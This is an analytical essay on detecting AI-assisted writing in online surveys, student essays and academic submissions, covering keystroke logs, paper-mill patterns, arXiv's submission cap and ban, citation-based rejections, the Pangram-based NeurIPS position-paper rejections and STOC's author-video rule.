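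Two later studies tried to count them and got very different results. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. An automated check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged answers were poor. This suggests they came from older scripted bots, because chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

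Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* reports that Prolific funded the study and built the check, which had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood told the site that outsiders cannot verify the claims because Prolific has not given them access to the tool. With no errors among only 124 people, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 2.4%, so on platforms where the flag rate was 1% or lower, every flag could be a mistake. The validation covered five AI systems but not Westwood's program, so it is unknown how often the check misses AI respondents designed to avoid detection.

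By contrast, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of respondents failed a set of AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed. If every automated respondent fails and honest people online fail as often as those tested in person, about 4% of respondents on the best platform are automated and about 40% on the worst. Nearly two in five flags on the best platform would then be false. The real shares of automated respondents may be lower, because people unwatched at home are probably more careless than people in a laboratory.

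| Source | Where | Sign | Share flagged or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk, summaries | Keystrokes and a classifier | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, survey | Copy and paste, own admission | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk, survey | Copy and paste, own admission | 84% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific, three studies | Pasting or too few keystrokes | 9% |
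| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | MTurk | Automated check for AI agents | 11–16% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Other platforms | Automated check for AI agents | At most 1% |
| *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* | Seven platforms | AI tests | 6–41% |

The first four rows concern people who get help from a model, and the last three concern programs that answer on their own. Much of the public argument about "AI in surveys" mixes these cases. The two figures for people on Prolific are close, though the 8% represents only four people.

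A respondent's full set of answers may reveal more than any single answer. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) introduces a collection of survey answers that models had revised, written outright or produced while playing a persona, and finds that AI use also shows in patterns across everything a respondent wrote.

### Composing and copying out

Teachers and examiners can collect the same kind of evidence for longer work. A keystroke log records when a writer presses and releases each key. Online word processors automatically keep a less detailed record, the version history, which stores successive states of the document.

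Kundu, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, explain why a keystroke log might distinguish composing from copying. Someone composing has to find ideas, put them into words, type them and evaluate the result. Finding ideas shows up as pauses at the start and between sentences, and evaluation as jumps back to rewrite earlier passages. Someone copying a finished text only has to type, so the log shows less planning and revising.

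Pasted text is easier to spot, because a large block appears at once. The *NIRVANA* (2026) dataset contains replayable recordings of students writing essays with access to ChatGPT, and a graph of their word count shows a jump where they pasted. Researchers using the dataset can also see the students' chatbot queries. A teacher who has only the version history sees the jump but not its source, which may be the student's own notes or a draft in another program.

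Kundu and colleagues tested how well typing patterns distinguish original writing from assisted or copied writing. They had 40 students answer questions twice, once unaided and once with the internet and tools such as ChatGPT, and also used two older collections in which people composed some texts and copied others. A neural network was 75% to 86% accurate when they trained and tested it under the same conditions, such as on the same keyboard. When the conditions differed, accuracy ranged from 52%, barely better than chance, to 81%.

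Kundu and colleagues set the threshold where the two error rates are about equal, so even the best result implies that the program wrongly flags around 14% of honest work. In a class of 200 where 20 students copied from a chatbot, it would catch about 17 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 26 of the other 180, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

Other experiments have had better results. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) cites one by Zhang, Deane and Hao in which a classifier distinguished copied from composed writing with more than 95% accuracy, but under controlled conditions. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025), which extends the study by Kundu and colleagues, reports that keystroke models outperformed detectors that read only the text, though the keystroke models performed worse under harder conditions.

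Honest writers differ a great deal, which limits all of these programs. People type faster and pause less when they know a topic well, so a well-prepared student may look more like someone copying than a struggling student does. A student who types up a handwritten draft is copying their own work. Comparing a student's writing record with those of their earlier essays helps less than one might expect. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* cites work showing that only a few keystroke measures stay even moderately stable when the same person writes on different topics.

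### What a typing record can't establish

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, examined detectors that rely on timing alone. One of their main measures is how irregular the typing is:

δ = σ/μ

where μ is the average interval between keystrokes and σ is the standard deviation of those intervals. In 13,000 sessions by human typists the average δ was 0.99. For simulated automatic typing it was 0.15, so a threshold of 0.27 separated the two perfectly.

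The measure does not show who composed the text, which is what examiners care about. In 34 sessions where people typed out essays that a model had written, the average δ was also 0.99 and all 34 passed, because a person was still doing the typing. Programs can also generate fake typing records, and five classifiers accepted at least 99.8% of those that Condrey tried. The classifiers had been trained only on human typing and crude automatic input, so training them on better imitations might help. Raising the threshold would not help much, because a value of 0.8 would already reject 16% of honest typists.

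Condrey concludes that systems relying only on keystroke timing can confirm that a person operated the keyboard but not that the person originated the text. Kundu and colleagues also gave their program the keys pressed, including deletions, which is presumably part of why it could tell composing from copying at all. Condrey suggests checking whether the revisions make sense as steps towards the final text. A record of an argument changing after a new result is harder to invent than a plausible typing rhythm.

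A detailed writing record is more useful to an author answering an accusation than to a screener looking for suspects, and NeurIPS asked for version histories when authors appealed. The lack of a record shows very little, since many honest people write in programs that keep none or paste their final draft into a new file.

Collecting such records also intrudes on writers' privacy. Kundu and colleagues note that researchers have used typing patterns to identify individuals, estimate their age and gender, and detect lies. Logs also keep deleted text, which is how Xu and Malkin came to see the words "Ask ChatGPT". Logs would keep an angry sentence or a private remark that a student decided to remove, too. Xu and Malkin told their participants in advance that they would record typing, clicks and internet addresses. An institution that wants to use logs as evidence should do the same, and decide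 beforehand who may read them and for how long.

### Patterns across many submissions

Paper mills produce manuscripts in bulk, so the evidence against them often lies in what several submissions have in common. Each of the patterns that publishers look for also occurs in honest work:

| Pattern | Why a paper mill leaves it | How honest authors produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Very many papers by one author | Customers buy several papers, or the mill reuses names | Heads of large groups sign everything the group publishes |
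| Improbable co-authors | Strangers buy places on the same paper | New collaborations, or a statistician who helps several fields |
| Shared contact details | One person submits for many customers | A department or hospital uses one office or network |
| Template papers | The mill changes a gene or a material and keeps the rest | Reporting guidelines prescribe the structure |

A journal that sees only one of the submissions can't notice most of this, as with the 11 papers by the same two authors described earlier.

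Survey research gives some idea of how much evidence a shared detail provides. In Xu and Malkin's study, 40.8% of the MTurk workers in the basic survey had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. That looks like coordination, but the comparison is again between two workforces. In the keystroke study of 928 Prolific participants, those who had submitted text they could not have typed were more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant. At that study's 9% base rate, a likelihood ratio of two would raise the probability that a participant had outsourced an answer to only about one in six.

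Several patterns together are stronger evidence than one, but a screener can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios, because the patterns tend to occur together in honest work too. A large hospital department may publish a great deal, share one office address and report every trial in the same format. Improbable co-authorship is a more useful sign here, because colleagues in a department have obvious reasons to know one another.

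None of these patterns is evidence of a language model, since paper mills were selling papers before chatbots existed. Language models probably make shared wording a less useful sign, because a mill that used to change a few words in a template can now have a model write each paper afresh. The customers, accounts and contact details remain, and replacing them takes more effort than delaying a review, because every new account needs a believable person behind it.

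### Limiting submissions instead of judging them

Speed and volume are weaker evidence of concealment where the rules allow machine help. A reviewer who may use a model to understand a paper will get through it faster, so a review that arrives too quickly for an unaided person shows that the reviewer used a model, but not that they broke the rules. Similarly, output grew unusually fast among authors with invented references, but it can also grow fast for an author who discloses a model's help and checks everything.

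arXiv permits authors to use AI if they disclose it, so it can't treat a burst of papers as proof of misconduct. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its October 2026 announcement, Boboris (2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators would restrict the few submitters far above it. AI tools have put that limit "up for debate". Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each submitter send in two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv works out better practice and improves its moderation tools.

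Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, so other authors may wait days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026).

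The cap requires no judgement about who or what wrote a paper, so it has no false positive rate in the usual sense, and no author has to answer an accusation. However, it holds back honest people who have more than two papers ready. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post that she discloses drafting with Claude, objects that rejected submissions count towards the limit, and that researchers who work with AI and laboratory automation can legitimately get from one result to the next within days. She argues that the cap ties the amount of science that enters the record to the time that volunteers have available. That is true, but the delays caused by the flood of submissions were already doing the same.

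The cap is also fairly loose because it applies to the person who submits, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit, and five colleagues who took turns could still submit 120 papers a year. A paper mill would need more accounts to do this, and arXiv had already made those harder to get in January 2026 by requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one.

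Submissions to arXiv kept rising after the cap. It received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.9% a month over the previous two years. One month is limited evidence, though, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

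The total number of submissions is a poor measure of whether a rule aimed at a small group of heavy submitters worked. If those submitters sent in fewer papers while thousands of others each sent in one more, the total could rise even though moderators' time was shared more evenly. arXiv could test the rule's effect by comparing how many papers its most prolific submitters filed before and after October, and by checking whether their co-authors suddenly began filing more.

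## Deciding what to do about a flagged document

With a cap on submissions, arXiv doesn't have to judge who wrote a paper. An editor, conference chair or teacher with a flagged document does, and a mistake can deprive an honest author of a publication or an honest student of a place on a course. A fair procedure starts with a quick screen and a check by hand. The screener then asks the author about the document, considers the reply, decides, and allows an appeal. Most of the organisers in the cases below left out at least one of these steps.

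### From a flag to a decision

A quick screen should decide only which documents a person looks at. That person can confirm a missing reference by hand but can't check a classifier's score that way, so they have to search the document for other evidence that anyone can verify, as ICLR required for papers in 2026.

A second person should agree before anyone imposes a penalty. At arXiv, a moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it, according to the technology news site The Next Web. The organisers of the 2025 position-paper track at NeurIPS reviewed each desk-rejected paper in two independent passes.

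The author should hear about the flag before anyone outside the process does. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* compares an AI detector to a metal detector, whose alarm doesn't lead to an immediate arrest. Pangram advises teachers to ask students how well they understand the material and what help they had from AI, and to look at the revision history. The company has a commercial interest in making its flags seem harmless, but the advice is good. Questions to the author should also be specific, such as "Which paper is reference 14?"

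### Adding up the evidence

Suppose one document in ten is machine-written, so the odds before any check are 1 to 9. A first sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 9, or 69%. A second sign with a ratio of 10 raises them to 200 to 9, or 96%, but only if the two signs are independent. The general rule is

final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂

where LR₂ has to be the second sign's likelihood ratio among documents that already show the first sign. If the second sign appears on exactly the same documents as the first, that ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 69%.

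| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| First sign, ratio 20 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| Second sign, ratio 10, independent | 200 to 9 | 96% |
| Second sign that partly repeats the first, ratio 2 | 40 to 9 | 82% |
| Second sign that only repeats the first, ratio 1 | 20 to 9 | 69% |

Two classifiers' mistakes usually overlap in part. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, described earlier, the combined false positive rate of 23 classifiers was 11.9%. It would have been about 21% if their mistakes had been fully independent, and 1% if they had been identical. Mistakes overlap much less between a classifier flag and a confirmed non-existent reference, because a plain prose style can trigger a classifier but doesn't cause people to cite papers that don't exist.

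The author's reply is evidence too. Suppose that 60% of wrongly flagged authors can show a convincing version history, and that 5% of rightly flagged ones can. If the probability that a document is machine-generated is 69%, a convincing history lowers it to 16%. Failing to produce one raises it only to 84%, because many honest authors keep no such record. On these numbers, a screener who rejects everyone without a convincing history would reject 40% of the honest authors they asked.

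How high the probability has to be depends on what a mistake costs. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives a formula. If c_FP is the cost of rejecting an acceptable paper and c_FN the cost of passing an unacceptable one, a conference should reject when

P(unacceptable | flag) > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as passing a poor one, the threshold for rejection is 67%, and the single sign in the table is just enough to meet it. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%, and only the two independent signs together meet it. A year's ban or a misconduct finding needs a higher threshold than a request to resubmit.

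The same post shows why even a perfect classifier can leave the decision open. It imagines three types of author:

- Type A authors have their own ideas and do a lot of the writing.
- Type B authors let AI do much of the thinking and the writing.
- Type C authors have their own ideas and get AI to write them up.

A good classifier flags almost no type A papers and almost all the others, so the share of flagged papers that come from type B is about p_B / (p_B + p_C). If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, that share is two thirds, which is exactly the threshold for rejection when a wrong rejection is twice as bad as a wrong acceptance. If type C makes up 25%, the share drops to 62%, and a flag alone no longer justifies rejection. A better classifier wouldn't change this, because its flags on type C are correct. Jessica's percentages are guesses, as the post says, and nobody has good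 figures. But any conference that rejects papers because of a flag relies on a similar guess, unless its rule forbids what type C does.

### Penalties for what anyone can verify

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich announced arXiv's penalty for unchecked language model output. Tay points out that he did so in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model generated. Dietterich's examples, listed by the technology news site 404 Media, include invented references, a chatbot's offer to make changes to a summary, and a note that the data in a table are illustrative and need replacing with real numbers.

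Dietterich wrote that after the year-long suspension, an author can post a paper on arXiv only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Sigurðsson described a milder practice to CERN Courier in July, saying that arXiv sets this condition in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically drops it after three such papers.

By default every co-author is liable, but Sigurðsson gave two exceptions. People listed without their knowledge have not consented, and arXiv would generally refer the matter to the institution of whoever added them. In a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the collaboration identify the member who posted without clearance, though arXiv may also suspend that person. A team of five gets no such exception, although there too a single person may have pasted in the references. The ban also applies to each co-author's other projects,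 so an innocent co-author loses more than they would from the rejection of one paper.

Dietterich said both the moderator and the section chair must first confirm the problem, and authors can appeal, according to the website AI Directory. Authors may have grounds to appeal because looking up the references can't show that nobody checked them. A false citation slipped past Topaz's own check, and it would have looked the same as one left by a careless author.

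Research-integrity specialists mostly support the ban but doubt that arXiv can apply it widely. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes it as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University points out that arXiv staff have to judge each case and answer each appeal. If staff act on only a few cases, authors have little reason to worry.

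The numbers support Richardson. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers that were lightly affected rose by 3.6 percentage points. If that rise has persisted, it comes to about 1,450 of the papers arXiv received in September 2026, and two people would need to confirm each one.

During final checks on papers already accepted for its 2026 conference, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found over 100 that cited non-existent literature. An automated system flagged the citations, and the programme chairs and senior area chairs reviewed every flag. The chairs then rejected the papers, acknowledging that some authors might already have made travel plans.

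ACL's rule is easier to apply than arXiv's because it covers non-existent references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so the chairs didn't have to establish that a machine was involved. In their statement, the chairs don't mention questioning the authors before the decision or allowing an appeal after it. All co-authors lose the publication, but according to a later update, they can resubmit the paper, only through the normal process.

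Security conferences do the same at an earlier stage. The chairs of USENIX Security 2026 rejected 21 of 1,181 valid submissions (1.8%) in the first cycle for citing papers that don't exist, according to a report cited by Stringhini and Blackburn. As chairs, Stringhini and Blackburn found the same problem in 8 of 408 papers at ACSAC 2025, another security conference, and in 11 of 298 in one cycle of ICWSM 2026, a conference on social media. They checked every flagged reference by hand, which is manageable at these numbers.

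Disagreement in cases like these is usually about what should follow, not about the facts. After an outside analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, the conference's board said that the content of such papers was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked for a formatted reference.

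In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica argues that a conference should treat invented references like invented experimental results, regardless of how many there are or how they got in. Authors cite work to support their claims, and excusing false citations tempts people to keep taking chances. She concedes that accidents happen. Just before a deadline, a friend of hers gave a model a complete and correct reference list to reformat, and the model added a non-existent paper that listed the friend as an author.

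A false reference is most like an invented result when the cited paper does not exist. It is less serious if a model garbled a reference to a real source, because the evidence exists and the author can name it, or if the model added an entry that the text never cites, because no claim depended on it. One email to the authors would usually separate these cases from the serious ones.

Stringhini and Blackburn object to letting authors fix their references, because the claims a model wrote to go with them stay in the paper. They have seen related-work sections in which every reference in one or more paragraphs was invented. Their objection is a strong reason to reject a paper if its authors can't say what they meant to cite, but a weaker one if they can produce the original source at once. In the latter case, ACL's penalty of going back through review seems harsh.

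### The NeurIPS position papers

The chairs of the 2026 position-paper track at NeurIPS rejected papers mainly on a classifier's score. Their policy limited AI to copy-editing, as described earlier, and required authors to state how they had used it. The chairs then ran Pangram on 969 submissions, and the company agreed to keep none of the data.

With Pangram's default windows of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of papers scored 90% or more, meaning the program flagged at least nine tenths of their windows. The chairs worried that Pangram could flag a long window when a model had written only a small part of it, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell to 12.7%.

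Shorter windows also give the program less text to judge, so it misses more machine text. The chairs tested this on ten position papers written by ChatGPT. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven reached 90% with the shorter ones. If those ten are typical, these misses alone would have cut 42.7% to about 30%. The actual fall to 12.7% suggests that many of the papers that dropped out mixed human and machine writing within the same long windows.

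In a second test, the chairs checked whether Pangram would flag editing that the policy allowed. They took one 100-word passage from each of ten papers published in 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They had GPT-5.5 work on the passages in 12 ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones.

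Zero wrong flags in ten is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%. The chairs had a larger control of 159 complete FAccT papers from 2022, none of which had half its windows flagged. That limits the rate to about 2%, but only for the default windows and for papers that no chatbot had copy-edited. Nobody tested the case that matters most under this policy, a paper that a person wrote and a model then copy-edited throughout. Errors would not average out in such a paper, because the same editing affects every window.

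The chairs then applied these rules to the scores from the shorter windows:

| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected, normally no appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or any author had another desk rejection | Rejected, normally no appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors declared that they had used no AI, or declared nothing | Rejected, normally no appeal | 22 |
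| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence | 123 |

In all, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) outright and asked authors for evidence on 123 (12.7%). The counts don't quite fit the scores. If 12.7% of papers scored 90% or more, that is about 123 papers, yet the first rule covers only 77. The other 46 or so were probably counted under the second and third rules, in which case only about 55 papers were rejected for reasons other than a score that high.

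Authors who wanted to keep their paper had to send a link to a version history by 15 June and mark the version from before they used AI, the one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the final one. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its output afterwards. The chairs said they would consider "well-motivated equivalents".

The chairs put the burden of proof on authors to spare the research community the work of telling careful users of AI from careless ones, which was also their reason for the policy itself. Author declarations were not enough, given how many submissions seemed to break the rule. The chairs expect audit trails to become standard. In her post on detection, Jessica adds that the call for papers had been clear, so the rejections shouldn't have been a surprise.

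The policy had not told authors to keep a version history, so the chairs were asking for records that an honest author had no particular reason to have. The request is also oddly framed, because someone who wrote every word unaided has no version from "before AI" to mark. The standard file is therefore least suited to the people a false flag hurts most.

The 178 had no chance to answer. That is defensible for the highest scores, because an appeal would rarely change the outcome and the five chairs already had up to 123 files to handle. It is harder to defend for papers that lost the right to appeal because of who their authors were. Under the second rule, if one author had another submission desk-rejected, co-authors who had nothing to do with that submission also lost the right to appeal. If that rejection also came from a Pangram score, the second piece of evidence partly repeats the first.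 An author whose natural style triggers the program will trigger it in every paper, so the 69% row of the table above applies, not the 96% row.

The 50% rule can look unfair because, at a score of 60%, an author who truthfully declares no AI use has the paper rejected, while one who admits using AI passes. The chairs presumably reason that a high score contradicts the declaration, and that a false declaration is itself a breach. The old FAccT papers support this reasoning, since none of them reached 50%. The rule also treats authors who left the statement blank like those who made a false one. Neither group can appeal, so an author could not correct a wrong flag, though these are rare here.

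The chairs published their account before the deadline for evidence, so it includes no outcomes for the 123. Those outcomes would test the procedure better than either set of ten texts, at least for scores between 80% and 90%. But withdrawing a paper or sending no evidence would not confirm a breach, because some honest authors would have lacked the records or the time.

### False accusations and the price of disclosure

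At Pangram's reported false positive rate of one in 10,000, a university that ran 200,000 unaided essays a year through the program would wrongly flag about 20. Each of those students would face a teacher who has probably heard, correctly, that the program is almost never wrong, and who would therefore mistakenly believe the student had used AI.

A writer's denial seldom settles whether a flagged document was machine-generated. Pangram rated a short story that won a prize in 2026 as entirely machine-generated, and one reader of Jessica's post replied that the author had unequivocally denied using AI. Outsiders can't verify the score or the denial, and the suspicion stays public whichever is right. Another reader compared the detection business to a protection racket, because even a tiny error rate gives writers a reason to pay to check their own work before somebody else does.

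Suspicion can also harm people without a formal accusation, since readers may mark down work they suspect, as the admissions officers studied by Isley and colleagues did. People who never learn of the judgement can't appeal it.

Suspicion of this kind also discourages disclosure. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs an author D, in lower marks or a more hostile reading, and that an author who hides it faces a penalty F with probability q. An author who thinks only of the outcome discloses if

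q × F > D

Looking up references would catch about 3.6% of machine-written biomedical papers, by the rough estimate given earlier. At that rate, the penalty for hiding machine use has to be about 28 times what a writer loses by disclosing it before disclosure is the better choice. So it is not surprising that He and Bu found so few disclosures.

Organisers can raise q, raise F or lower D. The 50% rule at NeurIPS raises q for authors who declare nothing, and in that respect rewards disclosure. But an author who had let a model write the paper could disclose this only by admitting to breaking the track's policy. FAccT has moved towards lowering D. Its 2026 conference banned text generated by language models and allowed only disclosed help with formatting, grammar or fluency. For 2027, authors may use AI to create content if they disclose it appropriately and take full responsibility for the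 work (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

Even where AI use is permitted, a reviewer may think less of a paper that mentions a chatbot. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the theoretical computer science conference STOC, suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if it says only that the authors used no AI. If every paper has one, its presence doesn't reveal whether the authors used AI. Its content still does, so reviewers have to judge the work and not the paragraph. STOC reviewers must also describe their own use of AI.

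### Asking authors to explain their work

For 2027, STOC has largely given up on finding out who wrote a paper. Everyone may use language models, but each paper needs a video in which at least one author explains it. The organisers worry that people can now generate papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors could not answer basic questions at a conference, which exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other.

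STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20 to 30 minute video on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties overcome. A listed author has to give the talk and be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare slides or edit the recording, but not to generate the presentation. The video can't add claims or supply a missing proof, and only reviewers and the committee will see it. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn.

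Every author has to make a video, so being asked for one isn't an accusation. The committee can consult the video when a reviewer suspects that a paper is AI-generated and that its authors don't understand it. An author who let a model find the proof but then worked through it until they could explain it would pass, and STOC doesn't object to this use of AI. Preparing for the check improves the work, much as looking up one's own references does.

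The video is an imperfect test of whether authors understand their paper. The organisers say they fear that authors can't answer questions, but a recording doesn't include any, and a rehearsed talk shows less about their understanding than ten minutes of live discussion. The video also tests only the speaker, so a second author may understand none of the paper.

Honest authors can fail too, because reviewers may reject a paper solely for a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits. Production quality doesn't count under the instructions, but some excellent mathematicians explain things badly, and others are speaking in their third language. Authors can email the chair to request an exception from any of the new policies, which may help someone with a disability that affects speech but is less likely to help a nervous speaker. Under a safer rule, a poor talk would lead to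 a live conversation before any rejection.

The remaining rules in STOC's call for papers deal with volume and responsibility. Each author may submit at most five papers, and all authors must be human and named. Authors must also post each paper to arXiv before the deadline. The organisers hope that named authors will stand behind their work, and that people will submit complete papers if everyone can read them.

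STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, and perhaps many more without the new policies. The public list shows 1,665. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the rules, but the total suggests that a video and a public name deter fewer people than the organisers may have hoped. Watching every 25-minute video once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and will probably do so mostly for papers that somebody already doubts.
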